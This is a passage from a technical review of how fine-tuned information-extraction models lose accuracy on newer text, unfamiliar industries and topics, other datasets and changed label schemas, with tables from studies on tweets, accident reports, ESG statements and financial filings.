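A team can update an outdated model by labelling new documents or by training it on newer unlabelled text, which is much cheaper to obtain. Luu and colleagues tested both. Before fine-tuning, they continued GPT-2's pretraining on text from either the earliest or the latest period. The table gives F1 on the latest test period for the two entity tasks.

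| Period of the labels | Period of the extra pretraining text | Tweets | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | None | 68.9 | 57.2 |
| Earliest | Earliest | 69.6 | 66.4 |
| Earliest | Latest | 68.9 | 66.8 |
| Latest | None | 74.6 | 72.5 |
| Latest | Earliest | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| Latest | Latest | 75.8 | 76.0 |

For the abstracts, extra pretraining on scientific papers raised the score by more than nine points when the labels were old, and the age of those papers hardly mattered. GPT-2 apparently needed to learn how scientists write, which it could do from papers of any period. New labels without extra pretraining still gave a better score than old labels with it. For the tweets, only new labels made a substantial difference.

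Other experiments with continued pretraining support the same conclusion. Ushio and colleagues tested three versions of a RoBERTa model whose pretraining on tweets stopped in 2019, 2020 and 2021. These versions scored 64.3, 62.9 and 64.2 on the 2021 test set, so adding the newest tweets did not improve on the 2019 score. When Agarwal and Nenkova continued pretraining on one year of tweets, entity recognition scores rose by 0.8 points with BERT and fell by 0.8 with RoBERTa. They had only 2,000 tweets per year, far too few for a fair test of the method.

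The main exception is ELMo, which gained 3.7 points on the 2020 news when Liu and Ritter trained its language model from scratch on newer text. The other experiments added text to models that had already learned from a great deal of it. Newer pretraining text can therefore close part of a gap, but the evidence comes from an older type of model whose original text was at least nine years older than the test articles.

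Switching to a better pretrained model can help more than new labels or extra text. On the 2019 tweets, Agarwal and Nenkova's GloVe model scored 54.1 with labels from 2014 and 63.0 with labels from 2018. With the 2014 labels, BERT scored 71.7 and RoBERTa scored 77.8. Switching models is a one-time gain, however, and RoBERTa improved further with newer labels.

Old labels are still worth keeping. In TweetNER7, RoBERTa-large scored 64.8 on the later tweets after training on 4,616 older ones, and 64.0 after training on only 2,495 tweets from the same period as the test. Training on the older tweets and then on the newer ones raised the score to 66.0. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro found that giving the most recent year extra weight can help a little. Their Flair model scored 74.7 on the 2019 tweets after training on all five earlier years together, and 75.5 when the 2018 tweets counted double.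 With GloVe, doubling the weight didn't help, but a final round of training on the 2018 tweets raised the score from 70.8 to 71.9.

### Labelling less, or letting the model label

One way to avoid new annotation is self-labelling, in which a model trained on old examples labels new documents and a second model trains on both sets. Agarwal and Nenkova report that this improved RoBERTa by an average of 1.8 points on the tweets, compared with 1.4 points from new human labels. The comparison favours self-labelling because the self-labelled model also had the old human labels, while the other had only one year of human labels. Training on old and new human labels together gave the best results.

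Ushio and colleagues could not reproduce the gain on TweetNER7. They had RoBERTa-large label almost 88,000 extra tweets from the test period, and adding these to the training data lowered its F1 from 64.8 to 64.3. They found that when the model got a name wrong, it usually made the same mistake in other tweets with that name, so training on those labels would only reinforce the error. Their original model had also been trained on about three times as many human-labelled tweets as Agarwal and Nenkova's, so it may have had less room to improve.

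Chen, Neves and Solorio (2021), in *Mitigating Temporal-Drift*, kept the human annotators but tried to choose better tweets for them. Their method looks for word sequences that have recently become more common:

Trend score = (recent frequency − past frequency) / (past frequency + k)

They set k to 0.1, which prevents division by zero for new word pairs. If frequencies are counts, a pair that occurs 12 times in the recent tweets and never in the older ones scores 12/0.1 = 120, while a pair that went from 50 occurrences to 60 scores 10/50.1 ≈ 0.2. A tweet's score is the sum of its word pairs' scores, and annotators would label the highest-scoring tweets.

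The researchers simulated this on the 2014–2018 tweets, which already had labels, and tested the models on tweets from 2019. With 1,000 training tweets, using trending tweets instead of random ones raised F1 from 53.1 to 58.8 for a BiLSTM with GloVe vectors, from 67.3 to 70.0 for BERT, and from 62.7 to 67.9 for BERTweet, a BERT-style model pretrained on tweets.

But the 1,000 trending tweets contained 1,214 entities, and the random ones only 684. Adding up scores over a whole tweet favours longer tweets, and trending phrases are often names. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the larger number of entities. A comparison with random tweets containing equally many entities would show whether being recent matters. It would also be fairer, because a tweet with more names probably takes longer to annotate.

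### Why do some studies find a loss and others none?

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they make two different comparisons. Agarwal and Nenkova's columns test one model on older and newer text, while their rows test models trained on older and newer labels on the same text. RoBERTa did not deteriorate significantly in the columns, but it did benefit from newer labels in the rows. Liu and Ritter's comparison of old and new articles corresponds to a column, and the degradation score of Luu and colleagues corresponds to a row. If the later documents are easier, a model can show no decline on them and still do worse than one trained on newer labels.

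Pretraining explains much of the remaining difference. The best evidence comes from Agarwal and Nenkova's models on the same tweets. A network that started from random word vectors, with no pretraining, scored 21.8 on the 2015 tweets but only 10.1 on those from 2019, even though the 2019 labels were cleaner. GloVe's score fell only slightly over the same years, and RoBERTa's rose. A network without pretraining learns words only from its labelled examples, so it has little information about new ones.

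It is less clear whether pretraining helps because it teaches a model about language in general or because it includes text from the test years. RoBERTa's pretraining text extends into early 2019 and so overlaps with the tweets. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that the overlap matters, partly because a model with ELMo vectors did not deteriorate either, although ELMo's pretraining text stops in 2011. But that model's scores also include the unusual 2019 test set. Their stronger evidence comes from *New York Times* articles published from 1987 to 2004. RoBERTa's pretraining included text from that whole period and later, but the model still got worse at assigning later articles to sections of the newspaper. Its F1 fell from 84.2 to 78.2, while a model trained on recent labels reached 86.6.

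Some of the loss occurs because later text mentions different names. In the tweets of Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro, the closer the training year was to 2019, the more of its names also appeared in the 2019 tweets. This overlap grew most for organisations, which also had the largest improvement in F1. However, recall on names that were absent from the training tweets improved too, from 53.7% with 2014 training data to 64.4% with 2018 data for GloVe, and from 56.6% to 60.0% for Flair. The models must have learned something besides names from the newer tweets, such as the contexts in which people mentioned them. People's names had the least overlap of the three types but the highest F1, so contexts can make up for unfamiliar names.

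Within one study, a longer interval usually means a larger loss, but this pattern does not hold across studies. RoBERTa-large gained 0.6 points over 24 years of news but lost 0.9 over one year of tweets. Genre could be the reason, since Luu and colleagues found that the language of tweets changes faster than that of scientific papers, news or restaurant reviews. But the two datasets also differ in the number of entity types, the amount of training data and the annotators, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of genre.

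### Where the findings stand in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a current fine-tuned extractor. Recent papers on entity recognition mostly test on the old collections without measuring the effect of time. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), for example, evaluates large language models on CoNLL-2003 and three other established benchmarks, so its scores on news still come from articles published in December 1996.

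Papers on change over time still cite the older results, sometimes in simplified form. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) cites Agarwal and Nenkova as evidence that a mismatch in time can harm performance. Their comparisons between old and new labels support this, but they found no significant deterioration in entity recognition with any of the four pretrained representations they tested. *A Study of Temporal Fusion Strategies for Named Entity Recognition* (2026) studies historical documents and notes that earlier work on drift in entity recognition focused on social media.

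*Drift Happens* provides the closest recent evidence. It tests models including ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, on classifying scientific papers up to 2025 and predicting star ratings up to 2023. The study kept the pretrained models fixed and trained only a small output layer on top. These models were less accurate than networks trained on the task data when tested on text from the training period, but their performance declined more gradually on later text. This supports the view that pretraining slows the loss of accuracy, but the study contains no extraction task, and a fully fine-tuned model may behave differently.

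The older findings therefore show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Pretrained models lose much less on later text than models without pretraining, and recent labels help even when scores look stable. But the 18-point loss of a 2016 tagger is weak evidence about a system that a company would build now. RoBERTa showed no loss on news, but it could still lose accuracy on filings or invoices. EUROPA reports a 14-point difference on court judgments, though longer lists of keyphrases may explain part of it.

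A new model's pretraining text probably includes news from 2020 and after, so testing it on CoNLL++ would not reliably show how much accuracy is lost on later text. This problem is even greater for prompted models. A proper replication would need articles from after the model's pretraining ended, labeled in the original style. It would also need a second model fine-tuned on equally recent labels, a comparison that CoNLL++ lacks.

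## How much accuracy is lost in an unfamiliar industry?

In the most direct test so far, models fine-tuned on accident reports from construction lost 3 to 5 points on reports from metallurgy and chemistry, and 10 to 12 points on one cleaning company's reports. The loss of 3 to 5 points is the better estimate of the loss from a new industry, because the cleaning company's reports also come from a different source. Most other experiments change the topic, genre or annotation instead of the industry, and their losses range from almost nothing to nearly 50 points.

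### From construction to metallurgy and chemistry

Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, used EPICEA, a French national database with written accounts of workplace accidents. A segmentation program divided the accounts into short "factual units", each meant to express one fact. Two experts then independently gave every unit one of four roles:

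- Work situation: the task, place, people or equipment, such as a worker cutting planks with a saw.
- Unfavourable condition: something that the account itself describes as wrong, such as a saw with no guard.
- Accident event: the unexpected event, such as the saw slipping and touching the worker's hand.
- Consequence: the reported harm, such as a cut, a hospital stay or a death.

The same four roles fit every industry because they describe what a fact contributes to the account, whatever its subject. For example, a fall from scaffolding and an acid leak are both accident events.

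This task covers only part of information extraction, because the models receive segments with fixed boundaries and choose a role for each one. A system that also had to find the boundaries would make further errors, and these might increase in a new industry too.

The researchers trained their models on 42,244 units from 6,040 construction accounts, and chose all settings on construction as well. They then tested the models unchanged on 22,456 units from metallurgy, 6,157 from chemistry and plastics, and 9,539 from the internal reports of a company that does industrial cleaning. Their measure is balanced accuracy, the average recall over the four roles:

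Balanced accuracy = (recall on situations + recall on conditions + recall on events + recall on consequences) / 4

The table compares three models. The first uses word counts, with more weight on words that occur in few units. The second uses Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a pretrained encoder that turns each unit into a list of 1,024 numbers. This encoder is "frozen", meaning that training on the construction data changes only a simple classifier on top of it. In the third model, training also changes the encoder.

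| Model | Construction | Metallurgy | Chemistry and plastics | Cleaning company | Average outside construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.9 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| Frozen encoder | 86.3 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 91.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 85.7 |

The fine-tuned encoder's scores outside construction are averages over ten training runs. Its gap is 3.5 points for metallurgy, 4.9 for chemistry and plastics, and 10.1 for the cleaning company. Two other fine-tuning methods had almost identical average scores, 85.6% and 85.8%. Their gaps were 2.6 to 4.6 points for the two EPICEA sectors, and 10.7 and 12.1 points for the cleaning company.

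The word-count model lost more in the EPICEA sectors, 5.6 and 7.2 points. If "furnace" never occurs in the construction accounts, that model has no information about the word, whereas a pretrained encoder has probably learned its usage from other text.

Fine-tuning on construction reports alone helped more in other industries than in construction. Compared with the frozen encoder, it added 5.6 points on construction, 6.7 on metallurgy, 6.8 on chemistry and plastics, and 12.9 on the cleaning company's reports. The encoder apparently learned what distinguishes the four roles in general, even from one industry's labels.

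### How much of the gap comes from the new industry?

The construction scores come from cross-validation, with each model trained on two thirds of the construction accounts and tested on the remaining third. The models tested on other sectors were trained on all the construction accounts. With equal training data, the construction scores would probably be a little higher and the gap a little larger.

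Two other design choices raise the construction score. The researchers chose settings that did well on construction. They also kept all units from one accident in the same fold, but not all accidents at one employer, so the test fold could include workplaces that also appeared in the training data.

Metallurgy and chemistry accounts may also be harder to label. Before discussing their disagreements, the two experts gave the same role to 92.1% of the construction units, 90.3% of the metallurgy units and 89.3% of the chemistry and plastics units. The models' scores follow the same order, so unfamiliarity may not explain all of the 3 to 5 points lost. The paper has no control model trained on metallurgy accounts to check this.

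### Why the cleaning company's reports were harder

The test changes both the industry and the source of the reports, so some differences between the two sets have nothing to do with cleaning. The cleaning company's reports come from its internal reporting process, whereas EPICEA exists to document how accidents happen so that others can prevent them. The company's reports average fewer than two units each, compared with about seven in EPICEA. They contain less about the work situation and more about events and consequences, and they rarely mention unfavourable conditions. Yapi and colleagues also ran the segmentation program with different settings for this corpus because its format was different.

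The different mix of roles cannot explain the lower score by itself, because balanced accuracy gives each of the four roles equal weight however often it occurs. If the company's staff described each role exactly as the EPICEA accounts do and only the frequencies differed, a fixed model would correctly identify the same share of events, of consequences and so on. The score would then stay the same apart from chance. Since it fell, the wording within the roles, the boundaries or the labels must also differ.

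Ambiguous text does not explain the lost accuracy well either, since the experts agreed on 93.6% of the company's units, more than in any EPICEA sector. About two thirds of their disagreements were over whether a unit described an event or a consequence. For example, a statement that a door struck someone's hand describes an event unless it also mentions an injury. The experts could consult the rest of the report when a unit was unclear, while the models saw only the unit.

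If cleaning is about as different from construction as chemistry is, the new industry and the new source would each account for roughly half of the 10-point gap. This split is a guess, since nobody has measured how different cleaning is. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing the same models on cleaning accidents from EPICEA or on a construction company's internal reports.

Scores on the company's reports also varied much more between runs. Across the ten runs, the fine-tuned encoder's score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on those reports and 0.2 on metallurgy. In a first single run on the company's reports, a method called SoftTriple scored 82.4 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 81.3, but averaged over ten runs, SoftTriple scored 81.0 and ordinary fine-tuning 81.8.

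Construction scores were little help in predicting which model would do well on the company's reports. Models with only the last one, two or three encoder layers fine-tuned scored between 89.3 and 89.8 on construction, but between 72.6 and 76.0 on the company's reports. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain the differences between the models, but a developer with only construction data could not have foreseen the lower scores or their wider range.

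### New topics in sustainability reports

Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks*, tested a task that does require finding spans. Their dataset, A3CG, has 2,004 statements from the sustainability reports of companies listed in Singapore. A system has to extract each "aspect", meaning a sustainability goal, activity or thing, and decide whether the company has acted on it, plans to act or leaves this unclear. For example, given the invented sentence "Brennick Cement will halve water use at its Baltic plants by 2027", it should extract "water use" and label it "planning".

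Annotators also assigned every aspect to one of ten categories, such as emissions control, workplace or business compliance. Ong and colleagues used the categories to make three folds, each leaving three or four categories out of training. The first fold leaves out emissions, waste and resource use, the second mainly safety and workplace matters, and the third outreach, management and business compliance. Every fold has 850 training statements, 270 test statements on seen categories and 270 on unseen ones.

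The categories in A3CG are topics rather than industries. A bank and an oil company both write about emissions, and the same company's statements can appear in both the training and test data. A3CG therefore shows how extraction performs on topics left out of the training examples.

The table gives F1 for complete pairs of aspect and action, averaged over the three folds. The fine-tuned models are the general language model T5 and two systems the researchers adapted from ones designed to find opinions about particular aspects of a product.

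| Model | Type | Seen categories | Unseen categories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Fine-tuned | 64.90 | 41.12 | 23.78 |
| CONTRASTE | Fine-tuned | 67.47 | 46.34 | 21.13 |
| GRACE | Fine-tuned | 61.96 | 47.51 | 14.45 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, no examples | 35.73 | 35.95 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted, no examples | 39.80 | 38.18 | 1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted, five examples | 42.95 | 42.03 | 0.92 |
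| DeepSeek V3 | Prompted, no examples | 41.96 | 41.08 | 0.88 |

Nine of the ten fine-tuned models lost between 14 and 25 F1 points on unseen categories. The tenth lost 7, but its F1 on seen categories was only 33. CONTRASTE scored best on seen categories and GRACE on unseen ones, but GRACE's lead was only 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance with test sets of 270 statements.

The unseen test sets are probably not much harder in general. The prompted models learned from none of the training statements, so the split between seen and unseen data doesn't apply to them, and without examples they did about equally well on both. In the first fold, all four prompted models scored higher without examples on the withheld environmental topics than on the others, while T5's score fell from 57.9 to 43.0. Ong and colleagues suggest that language models have learned the most about environmental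 topics because people associate sustainability mainly with the environment.

The scores from prompts with examples are less informative about new topics, because Ong and colleagues took the examples from the same categories as the test statements. The prompts for the unseen test sets therefore contained labelled cases of the withheld topics. All four prompted models date from 2024, so GRACE's lead over them is weak evidence that it would beat current models.

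The fine-tuned models lost accuracy mostly because they failed to find aspects. T5's F1 for finding the aspect, regardless of how it judged the action, fell from 75.8 to 46.5, and recall fell more than precision for every fine-tuned model. Models trained without environmental topics typically missed even obvious phrases such as "carbon emissions". They had apparently learned to look for the subjects in their training examples, such as staff training and corporate governance, rather than for sustainability in general.

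The losses in A3CG are probably so much larger than in the accident study because a new topic changes which phrases the system has to extract. In the accident study, the four roles keep their meaning across industries, and every unit gets a role, so a model can't overlook a unit.

The loss also depends heavily on which topics are withheld. T5 lost 15 points in the first fold, 23 in the second and 33 in the third, where the unseen topics were outreach, management and compliance. Some prompted models also did worse on those topics, but only by 3 to 8 points when they had no examples.

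Larger fine-tuned models have not solved the problem. In *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same folds. Mistral-7B did best of the five on unseen categories, scoring 42.9, compared with 62.3 on seen ones. Their own version of T5 scored slightly higher on unseen categories, at 44.7.

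The paper also tests a training method that groups related statements and ranks actions from vague to concrete. This method raised T5's score on unseen categories to 49.0. But it widened the gap between seen and unseen categories for all five larger models, and four of them scored slightly lower on unseen categories than with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper describes the method as improving results on seen categories without harming those on unseen ones, which its averages for the larger models do not support.

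### Withholding news or peer reviews

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, controlled for the difficulty of the test documents. In their task, a system has to compare two texts about the same subject and extract the clauses on which they agree, those on which they conflict, and those with information found in only one text. The 22,558 pairs of texts come from three domains: news about events such as accidents and attacks, political news, and peer reviews of scientific papers.

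The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all three domains, and then again with each domain left out in turn. The table shows how many points of F1 the model lost on each domain when it was not trained on that domain.

| Domain left out | Agreement | Conflict | Only in first text | Only in second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event news | 1.59 | 1.86 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Political news | 1.79 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
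| Peer reviews | 6.67 | 4.79 | 5.23 | 5.40 |

Leaving out one kind of news reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because the other kind was still included. Both kinds include articles from the same collection, built from Wikipedia's current events pages. Neither kind resembles peer reviews, in which two scientists may criticise the same paper for related but different reasons.

Peer reviews are also the largest domain, with 11,000 of the roughly 25,300 original pairs, so leaving them out removed about two fifths of the training data. The smaller training set explains only a small part of the loss. In a separate test, removing three quarters of the training data lowered F1 from 59.98 to 57.82 for agreement and from 50.82 to 47.85 for conflict, so removing two fifths should lower it by less.

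Fine-tuning on news alone greatly improved Qwen3-8B's results on peer reviews. Its F1 rose from 39.3 to 53.0 for agreement and from 18.9 to 46.3 for conflict. Adding peer reviews to the training data raised these scores further, to 59.6 and 51.1. Compared with training on both, news alone therefore provided two thirds of the gain for agreement and 85% of the gain for conflict.

Language models produced the labels in this benchmark. The labels seem accurate, with an F1 of 94 for conflicts and at least 97 for the other types on 100 pairs that a person annotated completely. But a fine-tuned model may also learn patterns specific to the labelling models, such as where they begin and end a clause. Those patterns are the same in news and peer reviews, which could make transfer look easier than it would with human labels.

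### The same relations in different datasets

Studies of relation extraction often use "domain" to mean a subject or a dataset. *CrossRE* (Bassignana and Plank, 2022) applies one set of 17 relation types to 5,265 sentences about news, politics, natural science, music, literature and artificial intelligence. The frequencies of the types differ greatly between subjects. Music and literature have many relations between works and their creators, while news has many between opponents in wars or sports matches. The news sentences come from the CoNLL-2003 benchmark and all the others from Wikipedia, so a transfer from music to politics changes the subject and the mix of relation types, and a transfer from news to politics also changes the source.

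Contracts are harder to compare in this way because a lower score could come from a change in either the wording or the label schema. A lease specifies a rent and an employment contract specifies a salary, so moving an extractor from one to the other usually changes both.

Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025) found in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* that, for biographical relations such as place of birth, the way a dataset is annotated can matter more than its subject. They compared three datasets. TACRED-RE contains news and web text labelled by human annotators. NYT contains *New York Times* articles labelled automatically. If a database lists a person's birthplace, a sentence that names both the person and the place may be labelled "place of birth", even if the sentence is about something else. Biographical contains Wikipedia sentences with partly automatic labels.

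The models receive sentences with the two entities already marked and choose the relation, so this is again a classification task. The table gives macro F1 for LLaMA 3.1 8B on the relations that the datasets share. The last row gives the score for the same model when it receives only instructions.

| Training data | Tested on TACRED-RE | Tested on NYT | Tested on Biographical |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED-RE | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
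| NYT | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Biographical | – | – | 0.79 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The model trained on NYT scored 0.87 on NYT itself, the highest score in the table. On TACRED-RE, which also contains newspaper text, it scored 0.45, worse than the model with no fine-tuning. The Biographical test uses Wikipedia text, while both fine-tuned models were trained on news. The one trained on human labels scored 0.69 on this test, and the one trained on automatic labels scored 0.30.

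Arzt and colleagues attribute this mainly to the quality of the labels. In one NYT example, the sentence is about a man's death at his home in Warsaw, but the label gives Warsaw as his birthplace. Learning such labels can raise a model's score on NYT, but it makes the model worse at extracting information from other text. Differences in vocabulary don't fit the results, because training on TACRED-RE worked better for Biographical than training on NYT, even though Biographical shares more of its words with NYT.

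Other differences between the datasets could also contribute to the gap. In TACRED-RE, 17% of the first entities are pronouns, while NYT has almost only names, so a model trained on NYT sees very few examples with "he" or "she". TACRED-RE's sentences are also longer, with more words between the two entities. Arzt and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, but a difference of 39 points is too large to be explained by an unlucky run.

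On the NYT test, the model trained on TACRED-RE scored 25 points lower than the model trained on NYT. Some of those points can be earned only by reproducing wrong labels in the test, so even a model that read every sentence correctly would lose them.

### Which changes came with the larger losses

The studies use different tasks and measures, so their losses in accuracy are only roughly comparable. The table lists what changed in each test and how much the fine-tuned models lost.

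| Study | Test | What changed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Karmaker | One kind of news left out | Subject | 0.2 to 1.9 |
| Yapi and colleagues | Construction to metallurgy and chemistry | Industry and its vocabulary | 3.5 and 4.9 |
| Hossain and Karmaker | Peer reviews left out | Vocabulary, genre and source | 4.8 to 6.7 |
| Yapi and colleagues | Construction to a cleaning company | Industry, source, length of reports and label frequencies | 10.1 |
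| Ong and colleagues | Topics left out | Vocabulary and which phrases count as aspects | 14 to 25 for nine of ten models |
| Arzt and colleagues | One dataset to another | Annotation method, source and sentence structure | 10 to 49 |

Comparisons within a study are more reliable than the table's ranking across studies. In the accident study, the loss roughly doubled or tripled when the source and form of the reports changed along with the industry. In Hossain and Karmaker's test, the loss was several times larger when a whole genre was left out than when one kind of news was. On the Biographical test, scores fell another 39 points when the training data had automatic labels instead of human ones. In all three, the loss was smaller when the vocabulary was new but the kind of document was familiar.

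The effect of label frequencies remains unclear because no study varied them alone. They were similar across the EPICEA sectors, where losses were small, and different at the cleaning company, where the loss was larger. But balanced accuracy, unlike F1, does not change when only the label frequencies change, so this comparison is of little use for predicting losses in F1. An extraction system scored by F1 could lose more than the accident classifiers did if a new industry had an unusual mix of labels.

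Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of industry. Only the tests on metallurgy and on chemistry and plastics change the industry while keeping the database, annotators, labels and form of the documents the same. They cover two industries, one language and one starting point, and the models were given the text instead of having to find it. In the broader 12-industry test by Chun and colleagues, models also classify ready-made sentences, and the annotation rules differ between industries. Other possible comparisons, such as applying a model trained on company filings to earnings calls, also change the kind of document.

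Nobody appears to have published a test of finding and labelling spans in an industry absent from the training data, with everything else held constant. A company that plans to use its bank-report extractor on hospital reports therefore has no established figure for how much accuracy it will lose. It could estimate the loss by labelling a small sample of hospital reports under its existing guidelines. With 500 items from many different hospitals and a recall of about 85%, the standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 points. That is enough to tell a loss of 3 points from a loss of 10, provided that the company knows its recall on new bank reports at least as precisely.

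## What does the gap reveal about a model, and what can it not reveal?

A gap can arise because the model's training did not suit the out-of-distribution documents, or because those documents are harder for any model. New training data fixes only the first problem, so developers deciding whether to pay for new labels need a third score to separate the two.

### Separating difficulty from unsuitable training

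Suppose a model trained on reports up to 2022 has an F1 of 90 on held-back reports from those years and 82 on reports from 2025. The developers then train a reference model of the same kind on an equal amount of labelled text from 2025, leaving out the test reports. It scores 86 on the 2025 test set. Since even this model scores 4 points below 90, 4 of the 8 points the old model lost reflect the difficulty of the newer reports, and the other 4 reflect its training on older reports.

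Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use this split for changes of domain:

Gap = (old model on old text − reference on new text) + (reference on new text − old model on new text)

8 = (90 − 86) + (86 − 82)

The reference score cancels out, so the equation always holds. Reading the two parts as difficulty and unsuitable training requires some assumptions:

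- Both models have the same architecture, the same amount of labelled data and equally careful tuning.
- The label schema and the quality of the labels are the same in both periods. If the 2025 labels contain more errors, both models lose points on them, and the loss looks like difficulty.
- The reference model's training documents are no more closely related to its test documents than the old model's were to the in-distribution test set. The control model in *Wild-Time*, which had probably trained on its own test headlines, would fail this condition.

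Either part can be negative. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others, so both gaps are 15 points. Reference models trained on those two domains score 80 and 70. In the second domain, the original model already does better than the reference model, so new labels would probably not help much. If the new documents are easier, there may be no gap even though a reference model would do better, as with RoBERTa on the 2019 tweets.

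The split also depends on the amount of labelled data. Li (2026), in *From Fine-tuning to Prompting*, fine-tuned BERT on each of 12 entity datasets, once with 948 sentences per dataset and once with all the sentences, and tested every model on all 12 datasets. Two of them, BTC and WNUT17, contain social-media text. BTC has three entity types, while WNUT17 has six and concentrates on rare and emerging names. The table shows the split for the BTC model's gap on WNUT17, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

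| Sentences in BTC and WNUT17 | BTC model on BTC | BTC model on WNUT17 | WNUT17 model on WNUT17 | Gap | Difficulty | Unsuitable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 948 and 948 | 62 | 16 | 15 | 46 | 47 | −1 |
| 9,318 and 5,591 | 87 | 24 | 70 | 63 | 17 | 46 |

With the small samples, a model trained on WNUT17 did no better on WNUT17 than one trained on BTC, so the whole gap counts as difficulty. With the full datasets, most of the gap counts as unsuitable training. Difficulty in this sense depends on the kind of model and the amount of training data, and a reference model trained on only a few new documents will exaggerate it.

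### How much of a typical gap is difficulty?

Calderon and colleagues measured both parts of the gap, differences in difficulty and unsuitable training, for more than 14,000 combinations of model and domain shift across seven language tasks. Within each task, all domains had the same amount of labelled data. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the gap on five of the seven tasks. Some association is automatic because difficulty is part of the gap, but unsuitable training varied less than difficulty from shift to shift on every task.

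The tasks do not include entity or relation extraction. The closest is aspect-based sentiment analysis, which deals with opinions about particular features of a product. On that task, difficulty accounted for only 27% of the variation for fine-tuned models, and their average loss was 23 points. A large gap in a fine-tuned extractor may therefore reflect a training problem more often than the other tasks suggest.

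For prompted models on the same task, difficulty accounted for 99% of the variation. A prompted model is considered shifted here if the examples in its prompt come from another domain. GPT-4's largest gap was 28.9 points, but it never scored more than 6.9 points below its score with examples from the right domain. The models date from 2023 and earlier, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date, but the same mistake is easy to make with a current model.

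If researchers train and test on every domain in turn, as Chun and colleagues did with 12 industries, differences in difficulty between domains cancel out of the average gap. A time-shifted test usually runs only from old to new, so any difference in difficulty between the two periods remains in the gap.

### When the label schema causes the loss

A model cannot return a label it has never learned, so a test that requires such labels can make a good model look fragile. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *OODREB*, a benchmark for relation extraction, that a test with entirely different labels is a zero-shot test, meaning the model has had no examples of the task. In Li's experiments, the collections of scientific abstracts and anatomical texts share no entity types with the other datasets. Every model trained on another dataset scored 0.00 on them, which could be predicted from the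 lists of labels alone.

*Effective Performance Measurement* (Aavang, Tjalk-Bøggild and colleagues, 2026) provides a less obvious case, testing two fine-tuned models on three sets of US company filings. SEC-BERT-BASE was trained on the FiNER-139 training set, and BERT-SL1000 comes from the work on HiFi-KPI. The third set is new and covers 2023 and 2024 filings by 20 large companies. The last two columns show how many of the officially tagged figures each model marked with any filing label, right or wrong.

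| Test set | Labels in the dataset | Micro F1, SEC-BERT-BASE | Micro F1, BERT-SL1000 | Figures marked, SEC-BERT-BASE | Figures marked, BERT-SL1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER-139 | 139 | 0.842 | 0.662 | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| HiFi-KPI | about 198,000 | 0.240 | 0.501 | 39.7% | 97.8% |
| New filings set | about 1,600 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 32.7% | 97.3% |

SEC-BERT-BASE lost 60 F1 points on HiFi-KPI and 78 on the new set, where it kept 7% of its original F1. BERT-SL1000 gained 16 points on FiNER-139 but lost 36 on the new set. These scores alone contradict the paper's statement that neither model suffers a catastrophic drop between the filing datasets.

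Aavang and colleagues explain that the large number of labels limits the scores. The new set also includes special labels, which neither model can produce, for dollar amounts and percentages that have no official tag. If a model has the right label for only a share c of the items, its recall can't exceed c, and even with perfect precision its F1 can't exceed 2c/(1 + c). This limit is 0.33 when c = 0.20 and 0.06 when c = 0.03, and SEC-BERT-BASE scored about 0.06. The limit is a good reason not to attribute the drop to weak robustness, but it doesn't establish that the models are robust.

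The percentages of marked figures in Aavang and colleagues' confusion matrices are better evidence. BERT-SL1000 found almost as many of the tagged figures in the new set as in HiFi-KPI, so its performance fell because it mislabeled them. The claim of no catastrophic drop therefore holds for this model's ability to find figures, but not for that of SEC-BERT-BASE, whose share of tagged figures found fell from 90.6% to 32.7%. The change of schema may explain part of that fall. FiNER-139 has only 139 tags, so training on it probably taught the model to skip other amounts, which was correct under the old schema but counts as an omission under the new one.

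### From filings to earnings calls

The same study then tested models on earnings calls instead of filings. A finance expert annotated ten transcripts with 934 facts, each linking a value to a description in the speaker's words, such as "iPhone revenue". All five models trained on filings had an exact F1 of 0.0%, while the prompted Gemini 3 Pro reached 11.5%.

Exact F1 requires the predicted value and label to match the annotation word for word. A model trained on filings returns official tags such as "DeferredTaxAssetsGross", which a manager is unlikely to say aloud, so it had almost no chance of scoring. Gemini's prompt included four worked examples and rules for composing labels based on the annotator's guidelines. The comparison therefore tested whether a model had been shown the new schema as well as how well it could process speech.

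Gemini was still far ahead on a more lenient measure, in which another language model judged whether the predicted label meant the same as the annotated one. The judge accepted 45.5% of the annotated facts for Gemini and at most 0.9% for the filing-trained models. The filing-trained models clearly cannot do this job as they are, but the reason is still unknown, because calls differ from filings in genre, speakers and what they report. For example, Boeing's chief executive called free cash flow the company's primary financial metric, but it is missing from the filings. A fairer test of robustness would score only facts that both kinds of document report, such as revenue and net income, under shared labels. It would also include a reference model fine-tuned on labelled calls.

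### Separating new text from new labelling rules

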